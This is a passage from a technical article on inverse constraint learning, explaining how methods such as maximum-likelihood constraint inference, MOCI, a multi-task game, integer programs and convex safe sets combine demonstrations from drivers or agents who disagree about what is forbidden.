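# Learning constraints from demonstrators who disagree, and how minority behaviour comes to be treated as noise

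## What a learner infers from the things demonstrators never do

Constraint learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what an agent must not do by observing how demonstrators, who may be people or machines, carry out a task. Each recorded run is called a demonstration or trajectory. Engineers use constraint learning when a rule is easy to follow but hard to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Few people would think to tell a human helper this. A constraint in this sense is a limit that holds whatever the task, and the learner has to infer it from what the demonstrators never do.

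Most methods assume that all demonstrators keep to the same constraint. Suppose instead that a developer records a hundred drivers on a motorway in a country that drives on the right. Ninety of them never overtake on the right, even when the left lane is full and the right lane is empty. The other ten do it regularly and with care, and see nothing wrong in it. A method might learn a rule that forbids overtaking on the right because most drivers avoid it, or one that permits it because some drivers do it. It might also treat the ten as bad drivers whose recordings contain no information about the rule. The result depends on the method's formulas, many of which derive from a single model published in 2019.

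### The maximum-entropy model with a hard constraint

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (such as a car's position and speed), the actions available in each state, the probabilities of each next state, and a reward, which is a number for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A trajectory ξ earns a total reward R(ξ). A hard constraint adds a forbidden set C of states or actions that no trajectory may contain, and everything outside C is the permitted set. A soft constraint instead assigns a penalty to each step and limits the expected total.

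Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the learner already knows the reward and must infer only the constraint. For example, a general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h, while a particular road has a limit of 100 km/h. The learner should infer that limit from the fact that drivers on the road never exceed it. Knowing the reward is a large assumption, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that researchers fix the reward to make the problem manageable, because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour.

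For the way demonstrators choose, Scobee and Sastry borrow the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \qquad P(\xi \mid C) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Z(C) is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how closely a demonstrator maximises reward. At zero the behaviour is random, and as β grows it approaches optimal. Scobee and Sastry fold β into the reward, as does the worked example below. The formula is exact only where every action has one certain outcome.

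The probability of a whole set of N demonstrations is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)} \, \mathbb{1}[\xi \text{ avoids } C]$$

If all constraints are equally plausible at the outset, the best one is the C that maximizes this product. The rewards of the recorded trajectories are fixed, so C affects the product only through Z(C) and through whether it permits each demonstration. Forbidding a state that no demonstration visited removes terms from Z(C) without changing the numerator, which makes every demonstration more probable. If even one demonstration visited the state, forbidding it reduces that demonstration's probability to zero, which makes the whole product zero.

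A driver stuck behind a lorry has three options: pass on the right (the quickest, reward 2), wait for a gap and pass on the left (reward 1), or leave the motorway and take a side road (reward −2).

| Way past the lorry | exp(reward) | Probability, nothing forbidden | Right forbidden | Right and side road forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the right | 7.39 | 72.1% | 0 | 0 |
| On the left | 2.72 | 26.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
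| By the side road | 0.14 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0 |
| *Z* | | 10.24 | 2.85 | 2.72 |

Suppose the learner watches ten drivers, all of whom pass on the left. If nothing is forbidden, the model's probability of seeing this is 0.265 to the tenth power, or about 1.7 in a million. If overtaking on the right is forbidden, the probability rises to about 0.62, and if the side road is forbidden as well, it rises to 1.

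If any set of states and actions may count as a constraint, the rule with the highest likelihood is therefore the one that forbids everything the demonstrators never did. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this absurd result and avoid it with a greedy algorithm. It repeatedly forbids the single state, action or feature (a property of a step, such as the colour of a tile) whose prohibition removes the most probability, and stops when the gain from the next one would be too small. They measure the gain by the fall in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the model's from that of the demonstrations. In the lorry example the divergence starts at 1.33, falls to 0.05 once overtaking on the right is forbidden, and reaches zero once the side road is forbidden too. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their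 experiments, the algorithm forbids overtaking on the right and leaves the side road open. A greedy search can miss the best combination, but they prove that it always removes at least about 63% of the probability that the best combination of the same size would remove.

If nine of the ten drivers pass on the left and one passes on the right, the ban on passing on the right has a likelihood of exactly zero, and the algorithm cannot infer it at any threshold. Scobee and Sastry state that the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly, and they leave relaxing this requirement to future work.

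Scobee and Sastry's experiment with people was not a demanding test of the condition. Sixteen volunteers walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers divided into one-foot squares. They derived the reward from earlier walks through the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares, and it also marked three free squares as blocked. People may differ in pace and route, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether one may walk through an obstacle, as they might about a traffic custom.

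### Avoidance is evidence only where the act was tempting

None of the ten drivers took the side road, but the algorithm inferred nothing from this, because under the model only 1.3% of drivers would have taken it even if it were allowed. Its absence from ten recordings is therefore expected with or without a ban. The absence of overtaking on the right is evidence of a ban, because 72% of unconstrained drivers would have done it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same reasoning with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but the expert takes the upper one, so the learner infers that something must be wrong with the lower bridge, without knowing that there is a lion on it.

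A learner will miss a real ban on an act that demonstrators have little reason to perform. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the true rules forbade, among other things, the diagonal step up and to the left. The algorithm did not infer this ban from 100 demonstrations, because an agent heading right would hardly ever take that step even without the ban. The omission is harmless for the same journey, but it would matter if someone reused the learned constraints for a journey to the top-left corner.

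Recent methods still depend on demonstrators having had something to gain by breaking a constraint. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, report that forbidding an unvisited state massively raises the likelihood of the demonstrations if the state lies on an optimal path, but hardly raises it if the state lies at the edge of the map. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, first learn from the demonstrations how the system moves. Their method then generates variations close to each demonstration that would have earned more reward, and treats these as examples of forbidden behaviour, on the assumption that an expert passes up an available gain only because of a constraint. The developer does not have to collect unsafe recordings,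 but the method assumes that every demonstrator obeys the constraint and that no small change within the rules would have improved any demonstration.

The accuracy of the inference also depends on how much of the permitted behaviour the demonstrations show. Shah and colleagues ran their method on a grid with water tiles that no agent could enter. It marked the water correctly, but also marked some ordinary tiles that the demonstrators had simply had no reason to visit. Over fifty repetitions, about 87% of the tiles it marked were actually forbidden. Kim and colleagues explain why demonstrations of a single task encourage such errors. Common training methods make the learner's behaviour partly random, so it has some chance of visiting every reachable state. The best way to separate the learner from the expert is then to forbid every state the expert did not visit. Kim and colleagues respond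 by pooling demonstrations of many tasks. Another common remedy is to choose the smallest sufficient constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes this as a search for the minimal set that maximises the likelihood.

### Goals, skill and the constraint itself

When two demonstrators behave differently, they may want different things. Shah and colleagues designed their grid around this case. One simulated expert prefers to walk on grass and another on rock, and neither may enter the water. Their method sorts the unlabelled trajectories by preference and fits one forbidden set to all of them. They compare this to city traffic, where one driver wants the shortest route and another the prettier one, under the same speed limit. Such differences mostly help the learner, because people with different destinations together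 show more of what is permitted.

Goals and constraints can be hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues imagine a shortest path that goes through a certain state and has a reward of 10, and a second path that avoids the state and has a reward of 9. The expert always takes the second path. This could be because the state is forbidden, or because entering it carries a penalty slightly larger than 1. An observer can distinguish the two explanations only if the second path's reward drops far enough below 9 that an agent with the penalty would go through the state. An agent with the ban would still avoid it. Similarly, a driver who finds overtaking on the right stressful and a driver who believes it is forbidden may behave the same way until both are in a hurry.

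Demonstrators also differ in skill, which the maximum-entropy model represents as β. A low β spreads probability over poor trajectories as well as good ones. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood uses a single reward, with β inside it, for all demonstrators, so it cannot represent differences in skill between them. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that its own method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would probably learn a different constraint under which they become optimal. This hypothesis is plausible but has no experiment behind it. A nervous beginner who never overtakes produces the same recordings as someone who believes overtaking is wrong.

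A learned constraint depends on the demonstrators' abilities and equipment, even when they make no mistakes. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. They prove that an idealised version of constraint learning recovers not only the places where the trees stand but all states from which a collision is inevitable, such as being just in front of a trunk at high speed. Those states depend on how the vehicle moves. A lorry driver and a sports-car driver who agree that only hitting trees is forbidden would therefore yield different learned constraints, and the difference in their brakes could be mistaken for a disagreement about what is forbidden.

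Finally, demonstrators may differ in the constraint itself. The ten drivers from the opening example are competent and are going to the same places as everyone else, but they believe that overtaking on the right is allowed. Researchers have studied this case less than the others. Of the eighteen entries in Liu and colleagues' table of algorithms, fourteen are for a single agent, and the four for several agents include methods, such as that of Kim and colleagues, that still look for one shared constraint.

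A minority can disagree with most demonstrators about the constraint in two ways. A *permissive minority* deliberately does something that most others consider forbidden, as the ten drivers do. A *restrictive minority* considers forbidden something that most others do. An example would be ten drivers who never flash their headlights at a slower car on a road where everybody else does. A single pass on the right shows that someone either considers it permissible or has made a mistake, and models that tolerate noise may treat it as a mistake. But the only trace of the refusal to flash is a slightly lower count of flashes in the data.

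### Union and intersection

If the demonstrators' constraints differ, a developer who wants one rule for all has to combine them. The words for doing so are treacherous, because "union" and "intersection" trade places when one speaks of permissions in place of prohibitions. Take two drivers and four actions:

| Action | Driver A | Driver B | Intersection of prohibitions | Union of prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
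| Overtake on the left | permits | permits | permitted | permitted |
| Overtake on the right | forbids | permits | permitted | forbidden |
| Flash headlights at a slower car | permits | forbids | permitted | forbidden |
| Drive on the hard shoulder | forbids | forbids | forbidden | forbidden |

The *intersection of prohibitions* forbids only what both drivers forbid, here the hard shoulder. It permits the other three actions, which are all those that at least one driver permits, so it is also the *union of permissions*. The *union of prohibitions* forbids whatever either driver forbids. It permits only overtaking on the left, the one action both drivers permit, so it is also the *intersection of permissions*. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the two forbidden sets and a bar means "everything else", then $\overline{F_A \cap F_B} = \overline{F_A} \cup \overline{F_B}$ and $\overline{F_A \cup F_B} = \overline{F_A}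 \cap \overline{F_B}$.

With more than two demonstrators, a learner can use a rule between the intersection and the union of their prohibitions. The rule can forbid an action when at least k of n demonstrators consider it forbidden. Then k = n gives the intersection, k = 1 gives the union, and a k just above n/2 gives a majority rule. Among the hundred drivers, the ten who overtake on the right keep that freedom only if k is 91 or more. Ten drivers who object to flashing headlights get their ban only if k is 10 or less. For k from 11 to 90, the majority prevails over both groups.

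Counting this way works only if the developer has each driver's list of prohibitions. A learner has only recordings. If Driver B never flashes the headlights in them, B may think flashing is forbidden, or may never have been stuck behind a slower car.

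## One constraint fitted to everyone's demonstrations

Most constraint-learning methods pool all the demonstrations and look for a single constraint that fits them, without counting how many demonstrators consider an act forbidden. If the demonstrators obey different constraints, Scobee and Sastry's likelihood still gives a definite answer, but that answer doesn't depend on what most of them do.

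### A single visit clears a state

Suppose n demonstrators contribute recordings, and demonstrator i never enters her own forbidden set $F_i$. Let $V_i$ be the states and actions that appear in her recordings, and V those that appear in anybody's. The learner cannot choose a constraint C that contains anything in V, because one recording through C makes the likelihood of the whole pool zero. C must therefore lie in the overlap of what each demonstrator has not done:

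$$C \subseteq \overline{V} = \overline{V_1} \cap \dots \cap \overline{V_n}$$

With full coverage, each demonstrator has at some point visited every state she permits. What she has not done is then exactly what she forbids, so $\overline{V_i} = F_i$. Forbidding everything unvisited gives the highest likelihood, as before, so the best constraint is:

$$C^* = F_1 \cap \dots \cap F_n$$

This is the intersection of the demonstrators' prohibitions. A greedy algorithm with a stopping threshold may learn only part of it, because the algorithm leaves out bans on acts that tempted nobody. A state that a demonstrator permits but can reach only through a state she forbids also counts as forbidden here, because she never visits it. Scobee and Sastry come close to this result when they warn that the algorithm may learn a less restrictive constraint if some demonstrations break the original one.

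For a numerical limit, the most permissive demonstrator sets the value. If three drivers keep to limits of 100, 110 and 130 km/h, the pooled limit is 130. For Drivers A and B from the earlier table, the pooled rule forbids only driving on the hard shoulder. A self-driving car that follows it may overtake on the right and flash its headlights on the same trip. Both drivers would object to that trip, A because of the overtaking and B because of the flashing.

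The number of people who avoid an act makes no difference unless it is all of them. When the greedy algorithm considers forbidding one more state c that nobody visited, the average log-likelihood of a demonstration rises by

$$\ln Z(C) - \ln Z(C \cup \{c\})$$

This expression depends on the model's rewards but not on the recordings. In the lorry example, the gain from forbidding overtaking on the right is ln(10.24/2.85), or about 1.28, however many drivers are in the pool.

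A permissive minority removes a ban after very few demonstrations. Under the model, a driver who permits overtaking on the right does it behind 72% of lorries, so recording one such driver behind one lorry has a 72% chance of removing the ban. With ten such drivers and one lorry each, the chance that none of them overtakes on the right is about three in a million. A restrictive minority has no comparable effect. If ninety drivers flash their headlights at slower cars and ten refuse to, the learner treats flashing as allowed because the ninety do it, and it would choose the same constraint if the ten flashed as well.

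For the same reason, adding demonstrators normally improves coverage and reduces false bans, but it also removes more of the bans that most people, but not quite everyone, respect. Suppose one person in ten permits a certain act and coverage is full. A ban on the act survives in a random pool of ten people with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. The probability falls to 12% in a pool of twenty and about 0.5% in a pool of fifty.

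Real coverage is rarely full. If $U_i$ stands for what demonstrator i permits but never did, the largest constraint the learner can choose is

$$\overline{V} = (F_1 \cup U_1) \cap \dots \cap (F_n \cup U_n)$$

The learner can end up forbidding an act if every demonstrator either forbids it or happened not to do it. This produces false bans on acts nobody objects to and preserves some contested bans by accident. Only 1.3% of free drivers take the side road around the lorry. If only one driver in the pool permits it, the learner needs about 52 recordings of that driver for an even chance of seeing it used.

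The same logic appears outside the maximum-entropy model. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) describes a method that learns logical rules for arranging objects from one person's examples. The method keeps only the clauses that hold in every example, then uses arrangements produced without the rules to estimate how likely each clause was to hold by chance. If two people who disagree supplied the examples, a single example with the fork on the right would eliminate a clause such as "the fork lies to the left of the plate". A clause may contain alternatives, so "left or right of the plate" could remain, which is again the union of permissions.

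### Different preferences, the same bans

The method that Shah and colleagues call Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI) does allow demonstrators to differ, but only in what they like. It assumes K types of expert. Type k supplies a share $q_k$ of the demonstrations and has its own reward $R_k$, a weighted sum of features such as the kind of terrain. The recordings carry no labels, so the probability of a trajectory is a mixture over the types:

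$$P(\xi) = \mathbb{1}[\xi \text{ avoids } C] \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)}$$

The condition that ξ avoids C is outside the sum and does not depend on k, so a trajectory through C has zero probability under every type. A single demonstrated visit to a state therefore shows that the state is not in C for any type, as in the simpler model.

Shah and colleagues fit the mixture by expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for data with missing labels. The learner starts with random preferences and no bans, and calculates the probability that each trajectory came from each type. If a walk over grass has a probability of 0.08 under one type's preferences and 0.02 under the other's, and both types are equally common, the learner attributes 80% of the walk to the first type and 20% to the second. It then recalculates the types' shares and adjusts each type's weights to bring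 the predicted terrain closer to the terrain in that type's trajectories.

The learner then uses the new weights to update the constraint. It considers banning only the states that no expert visited, and adds bans greedily up to a threshold, as in Scobee and Sastry's algorithm. Next, it reassigns the trajectories to types, and it repeats the cycle until the likelihood converges.

Shah and colleagues write that MOCI identifies a constraint only if forbidding the state raises the likelihood for every cluster. This condition gives small groups no extra protection, because the list of candidates already excludes any state the condition would rule out. Forbidding an unvisited state can only remove terms from each cluster's $Z_k$, so it cannot make any cluster's trajectories less probable.

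The threshold determines how many candidates become bans, and Shah and colleagues call adjusting it arguably the most critical step. They average the gain over the demonstrations, so that a given threshold means the same thing as the data grow, and cite an effective range of 0.01 to 2. With a single type of expert, a tile can be forbidden at a threshold of 0.05 only if unconstrained experts would have crossed it in at least about 5% of trajectories, and at a threshold of 2 only if they would have crossed it in at least about 86%. The method misses real walls when the threshold is too high and mistakes tiles the experts merely disliked for walls when it is too low.

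The grid with grass, rock and water measures six by six tiles, and both types of expert walk from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Shah and colleagues mixed ten trajectories from each type, and MOCI recovered both preferences. Its false bans on unvisited tiles are hard to avoid with a single start and goal, because a direct route crosses only 11 of the 36 tiles. In further runs, the rate of false bans was highest with very few demonstrations and levelled off as their number grew. It rose slightly when the grid grew to ten by ten while the number of demonstrations stayed at twenty.

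On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues compared MOCI with two older methods that assume one kind of expert. The constraint error, the mean squared difference between the true and the learned constraint, was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method, and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. If each of the 25 tiles counts as either forbidden or free, 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong tile and 0.25 to about six.

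A second experiment suggests that the clustering does not explain this result. Shah and colleagues generated fifty sets of demonstrations from two types of expert and ran MOCI on each set twice, once with K = 2 and once with K = 1, which fits a single set of preferences to all the experts.

| Average over 50 repetitions | One preference type | Two preference types |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
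| Marked tiles that were truly forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Forbidden tiles that the method marked | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Free tiles marked by mistake | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The two versions hardly differ, and the constraint error varies between repetitions by more than 0.03 in either column. Shah and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in how well the model explains the trajectories, but describe the effect on the constraint only as going in the right direction. The version without clustering already has an error about as low as the 0.027 in the comparison with older methods, so most of MOCI's advantage probably comes from something other than clustering, perhaps from learning the rewards along with the constraint. A small effect is to be expected, since both versions choose from the same list of unvisited tiles.

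None of these experiments involves a disagreement about constraints, because the environment makes it impossible for any expert to enter the water. If one expert could swim and crossed a single water tile, MOCI could never forbid that tile. The walkers' refusal to enter it would be recorded only in their preference weights, as a strong dislike of water that a large enough reward on the far side could outweigh. Shah and colleagues propose cancer treatment as an application, where patients differ in how they value survival against quality of life but share limits on toxicity. If doctors disagree about how much toxicity is too much, the method would learn the limit of the least cautious doctor in the data.

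The usual benchmarks would not reveal the problem either. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists ten simulated robot environments, each with one predefined limit, such as a maximum speed of 0.5. Another benchmark uses recordings of real traffic on German motorways, where researchers also study one speed limit (40 metres per second) and one minimum distance (20 metres) for everyone. Among the single-expert methods, *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* leaves demonstrations from several experts to future work.

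### A game between learners and a constraint

Kim and colleagues replace the likelihood with a game. Each of K tasks has a known reward and an expert who performs it safely. One player chooses the constraint, which is a cost function c that gives each state and action a number between −1 and 1. The other players are K learners, one for each task. Each learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible while its expected total cost J(π, c) stays at or below zero. The constraint player then compares the learners' policies $\pi^k$ with the experts' policies $\pi_E^k$ and looks for a cost function that makes this sum large:

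$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ J(\pi^k, c) - J(\pi_E^k, c) \right]$$

Such a function assigns a higher cost to the learners' behaviour than to the experts'. The learners train again under the new costs, find other ways to earn reward, and the cycle repeats. At the end, high costs remain on rewarding behaviour that the experts could have chosen but did not.

The intersection result would carry over if no cost could be negative. Kim and colleagues' pseudocode limits the constraint player to cost functions under which every expert has a total cost of at most zero. Without negative costs, the cost would have to be zero wherever any expert went, so the learned constraint would again forbid only what all the experts avoid.

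But costs can be negative, so an expert may offset a high-cost step with negative-cost ones. Suppose that ordinary driving has a cost of −0.1 per step and overtaking on the right has a cost of 0.9. A driver who overtakes on the right in one step out of ten has a total cost of zero, so this cost function stays among the candidates. It still penalises overtaking on the right, even though a recording contains it. But the learner can offset costs in the same way and may overtake on the right once for every nine ordinary steps, a limit that neither the permissive driver nor the restrictive ones had in mind.

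Among the candidates that pass this check, the sum over tasks favours those that fit the majority. Suppose nine experts avoid a state that their learners tend to cross, while the tenth expert crosses it. Raising the state's cost increases nine terms of the sum but barely changes the tenth, because that learner and expert both cross the state. Only the check on each expert's total keeps the constraint player from giving the state a high cost, which would fit the nine experts but not the tenth.

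That check is stricter than the assumption behind Kim and colleagues' guarantee for new tasks. They assume that the experts' total cost under the true constraint is at most zero on average over tasks. Nine experts with a total of −1 and one with a total of 5 satisfy this assumption, with an average of −0.4. But the pseudocode would discard the true constraint because one expert's total is above zero, and would choose among constraints that this expert satisfies.

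The experiments follow yet another rule. According to the appendix, a neural network gives each state a value between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues train it by regression, with a target of 1 for the learners' states and −1 for the experts' states. They weight all data equally and describe no check on individual experts. Take equal amounts of data from both sides, and let a state make up a share L of the learners' data and a share E of the experts'. For a network flexible enough to fit each state separately, the value with the smallest squared error is

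$$\frac{L - E}{L + E}$$

or zero where this is negative. When Kim and colleagues draw the learned constraint as a map, they count a cell as forbidden if its average value exceeds 0.5. This happens when L is more than three times E.

Under this rule, a single visit does not clear a state. Suppose a share p of the expert drivers permit overtaking on the right, and the learners, who start without a constraint, overtake on the right as often as these drivers do. Then E equals pL, and the value is (1 − p)/(1 + p). If 10% of the drivers are permissive, the value is 0.82 and the cell stays forbidden. It is cleared only if more than a third are permissive. These figures apply only to the first round, because the learners change their behaviour once the constraint takes effect. Even so, whether a behaviour is allowed depends on how common it is in the pool, whereas the pseudocode would let one expert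 exclude a constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which reuses the method to train safety functions for controllers, also describes the constraint as a classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's.

### Ten constraints or one

Kim and colleagues tested the value of pooling with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but it received a penalty of 1 for each step inside one. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column and began at one of two places on the left. The experts were policies that Kim and colleagues had trained with the true walls as their constraint.

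A network trained on one task's demonstrations learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained ten networks, one for each task, but neither the average nor the maximum of their outputs gave a reasonable map. One network trained on the demonstrations of all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls. Within one round of the game, the learners matched the experts' reward and safety on every task.

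The maximum forbids a cell if any of the ten networks does, so it is the union of their prohibitions. Because each network tends to forbid whatever its own expert did not visit, the maximum rules out any corridor that only some of the experts needed. The average, with a cut-off at one half, works roughly like a majority vote and closes off a corridor that leads to only one or two of the goals. The minimum would forbid a cell only if all ten networks did, so it comes closest to the intersection of their prohibitions. Kim and colleagues do not report a result for the minimum.

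All the experts in the maze respected the same walls, so the union failed because of poor coverage. The choice would be harder if the experts disagreed. If nine experts cross a cell and the tenth never does, the tenth may consider it forbidden or may have had a goal elsewhere. Pooling treats every such cell as off the tenth expert's route, which is correct in this maze by design, while the maximum treats every such cell as forbidden. The maximum would protect a restrictive minority's objection, but it would also forbid every cell that an expert had no reason to cross, and Kim and colleagues' maps show how quickly those cells close a maze.

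Better coverage would make the two cases easier to tell apart, but it is hard to get. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations determine a constraint exactly if there are as many sufficiently different expert policies as state-action pairs, and if the constraint limits what each expert does. Shah and colleagues' small grid has 36 tiles and five actions, so meeting this condition would take 180 policies. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too ambitious, since a learner has to be safe only in the states it has some reason to enter. Even so, a developer who wants many tasks will usually turn to many people, and each may bring a different constraint.

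A developer can also choose tasks so that each demonstration fills a gap in the data. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that models the unknown constraint as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm then requests demonstrations between the start and goal states expected to reduce that uncertainty most. If people disagree about the uncertain region, the result depends on who gives the demonstration. The algorithm will treat the region as allowed if a permissive demonstrator crosses it, and as forbidden if a restrictive one goes around it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a convex safe set from the demonstrations, which also permits mixtures of what the demonstrators did.

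### When no constraint fits

An older method can detect some disagreements, because it treats avoidance as a strict condition on the answer. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that each demonstrator takes the cheapest safe path, where the cost is a known quantity such as distance. Any cheaper path that the vehicle could physically have taken must then be unsafe somewhere. Their algorithm samples such paths at random, divides the space into cells, and gives each cell z a value O(z) of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, which is a search over whole-number values, must satisfy two conditions:

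$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \qquad\qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper path}} O(z) \ge 1$$

All cells of every demonstration are safe, and every cheaper path contains at least one unsafe cell.

Chou and colleagues show how much the lower-cost paths contribute on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle. Its 25 cells can be marked safe or unsafe in about 33.5 million ways. Four demonstrations alone leave 256 of these, and the lower-cost paths reduce them to three. No further task could separate the last three, because no lower-cost path passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt. The method can report a cell as unsafe only if it is unsafe in every remaining solution, which it checks by declaring the cell safe and testing whether the program still has a solution. An unvisited cell that no lower-cost path passes through remains undecided, whereas it would be forbidden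 under the unrestricted likelihood.

Now let Driver A and Driver B come up behind the same lorry. Call the cell behind it s, the cells beside it l (left) and r (right), and the cell in front of it e. A passes on the left, although passing on the right is cheaper. B passes on the right. The program receives these conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A's demonstration:} \quad & O(s) + O(l) + O(e) = 0 \\
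\text{the cheaper path A did not take:} \quad & O(s) + O(r) + O(e) \ge 1 \\
\text{B's demonstration:} \quad & O(s) + O(r) + O(e) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The same sum would have to be both zero and at least one, so no constraint fits, and the solver reports this. Given the same two recordings, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would treat the right lane as permitted, and its output would not show that A had avoided it.

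The contradiction does not show whether A believes that overtaking on the right is forbidden or failed to notice that the right lane was free. Some disagreements produce no contradiction. Suppose passing on the right takes two cells, r₁ and r₂, and B drives through r₁ and then leaves the motorway at an exit. The program now has a solution, in which r₁ is safe and r₂ is unsafe. A objects to the whole manoeuvre and B objects to none of it, so the learned constraint matches neither driver's view.

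Chou and colleagues include no slack variables, which would let the solver break a condition in return for a penalty, but their appendix has a rule for resolving conflicts. If a path that scores better than a demonstration has led the program to mark a cell as unsafe, and a new demonstration passes through that cell, they remove the better-scoring path from the program. They introduced the rule to correct errors from representing a continuous movement by a limited number of points. Applied to the two drivers, it deletes the evidence that A avoided the right lane and keeps the evidence that B used it. The ban disappears, as it does under the likelihood, along with the contradiction that had revealed the conflict.

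A probabilistic version of the program relaxes only one of the two conditions. Cells may take values between 0 and 1, and a lower-cost path that is unsafe with probability p needs a sum of at least p. The sum along a demonstration must still be zero. Chou and colleagues used this version for people who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees, because people do not find the lowest-cost path exactly. They treated a path that cost less than 90% of the demonstration as certainly unsafe, and let the probability fall to zero as the cost approached that of the demonstration. A path at 95% of the cost was unsafe with a probability of one half. This allows for a driver who avoids a cell out of clumsiness, but not for one who enters a cell by mistake. If A's lower-cost path has any probability of being unsafe, B's recording still contradicts it.

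When Kim and colleagues implemented Chou and colleagues' method as a baseline, they relaxed its strict requirements for both safe and unsafe labels. They assume that experts are safe only in expectation, so they replaced the integer program with a least-squares regression, which always has a solution. If one recording marks the right lane as safe and one inferred path marks it as unsafe, the best fit is one half. A lane that two drivers disagree about then looks the same as a lane where the data are unclear.

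## Convex safe sets and average cost limits when demonstrators differ

Scobee and Sastry's model, Chou and colleagues' integer program and Kim and colleagues' game all require each demonstrator's goal as an input. Lindner and colleagues drop this requirement in Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). The algorithm uses only how often each demonstrator does certain things, and it permits any mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour. Every such mixture is safe if the demonstrators all obey the same constraint, but if their constraints differ, the mixtures can include behaviour that all of them would forbid.

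### From recordings to a safe set

The developer first chooses d features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a step. In driving, one feature might be 1 whenever the car is speeding and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then estimates each demonstrator's feature expectations, the average discounted totals of these features under her policy π:

$$f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

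The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. In practice the algorithm takes the mean over the demonstrator's recordings, so each demonstrator becomes one point in d-dimensional space.

Next, the algorithm forms the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For two points it is the line between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. The safe set S consists of all policies whose feature expectations lie in the hull, which means that they are a weighted average of the k demonstrators' points:

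$$S = \left\{ \pi \;:\; f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i f(\pi_i), \;\; \lambda_i \ge 0, \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1 \right\}$$

The hull lies on one side of each of its flat faces, so each face gives a linear inequality of the form a · f(π) ≤ b. Lindner and colleagues find the faces with the standard Quickhull algorithm and treat each inequality as a learned cost with an upper limit. Given a new reward, an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy that gets the most reward within these limits.

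### The step that needs a shared constraint

Lindner and colleagues assume that each true constraint limits a weighted sum of the features. If the weights are φ and the limit is ξ, a policy is safe when φ · f(π) ≤ ξ. Take two demonstrators with policies π₁ and π₂, and a policy π whose point lies on the line between theirs:

$$\varphi \cdot f(\pi) = \lambda \, \varphi \cdot f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) \, \varphi \cdot f(\pi_2) \;\le\; \lambda \xi + (1-\lambda) \xi = \xi$$

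The same argument covers any number of demonstrators and constraints, so every policy in S is safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that S is the largest set with this guarantee, because any policy outside S would break some possible constraints that all the demonstrators obey.

The middle inequality requires a shared constraint because it assumes that both demonstrators keep the same weighted sum below the same limit. If the limit applies only to the first demonstrator, φ · f(π₂) need not stay below it, and the proof fails.

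Suppose Driver A speeds in at most 20% of steps but does not mind driving close to the car ahead. Driver B keeps too short a distance in at most 20% of steps but does not mind speeding. Each uses the freedom that the other rejects:

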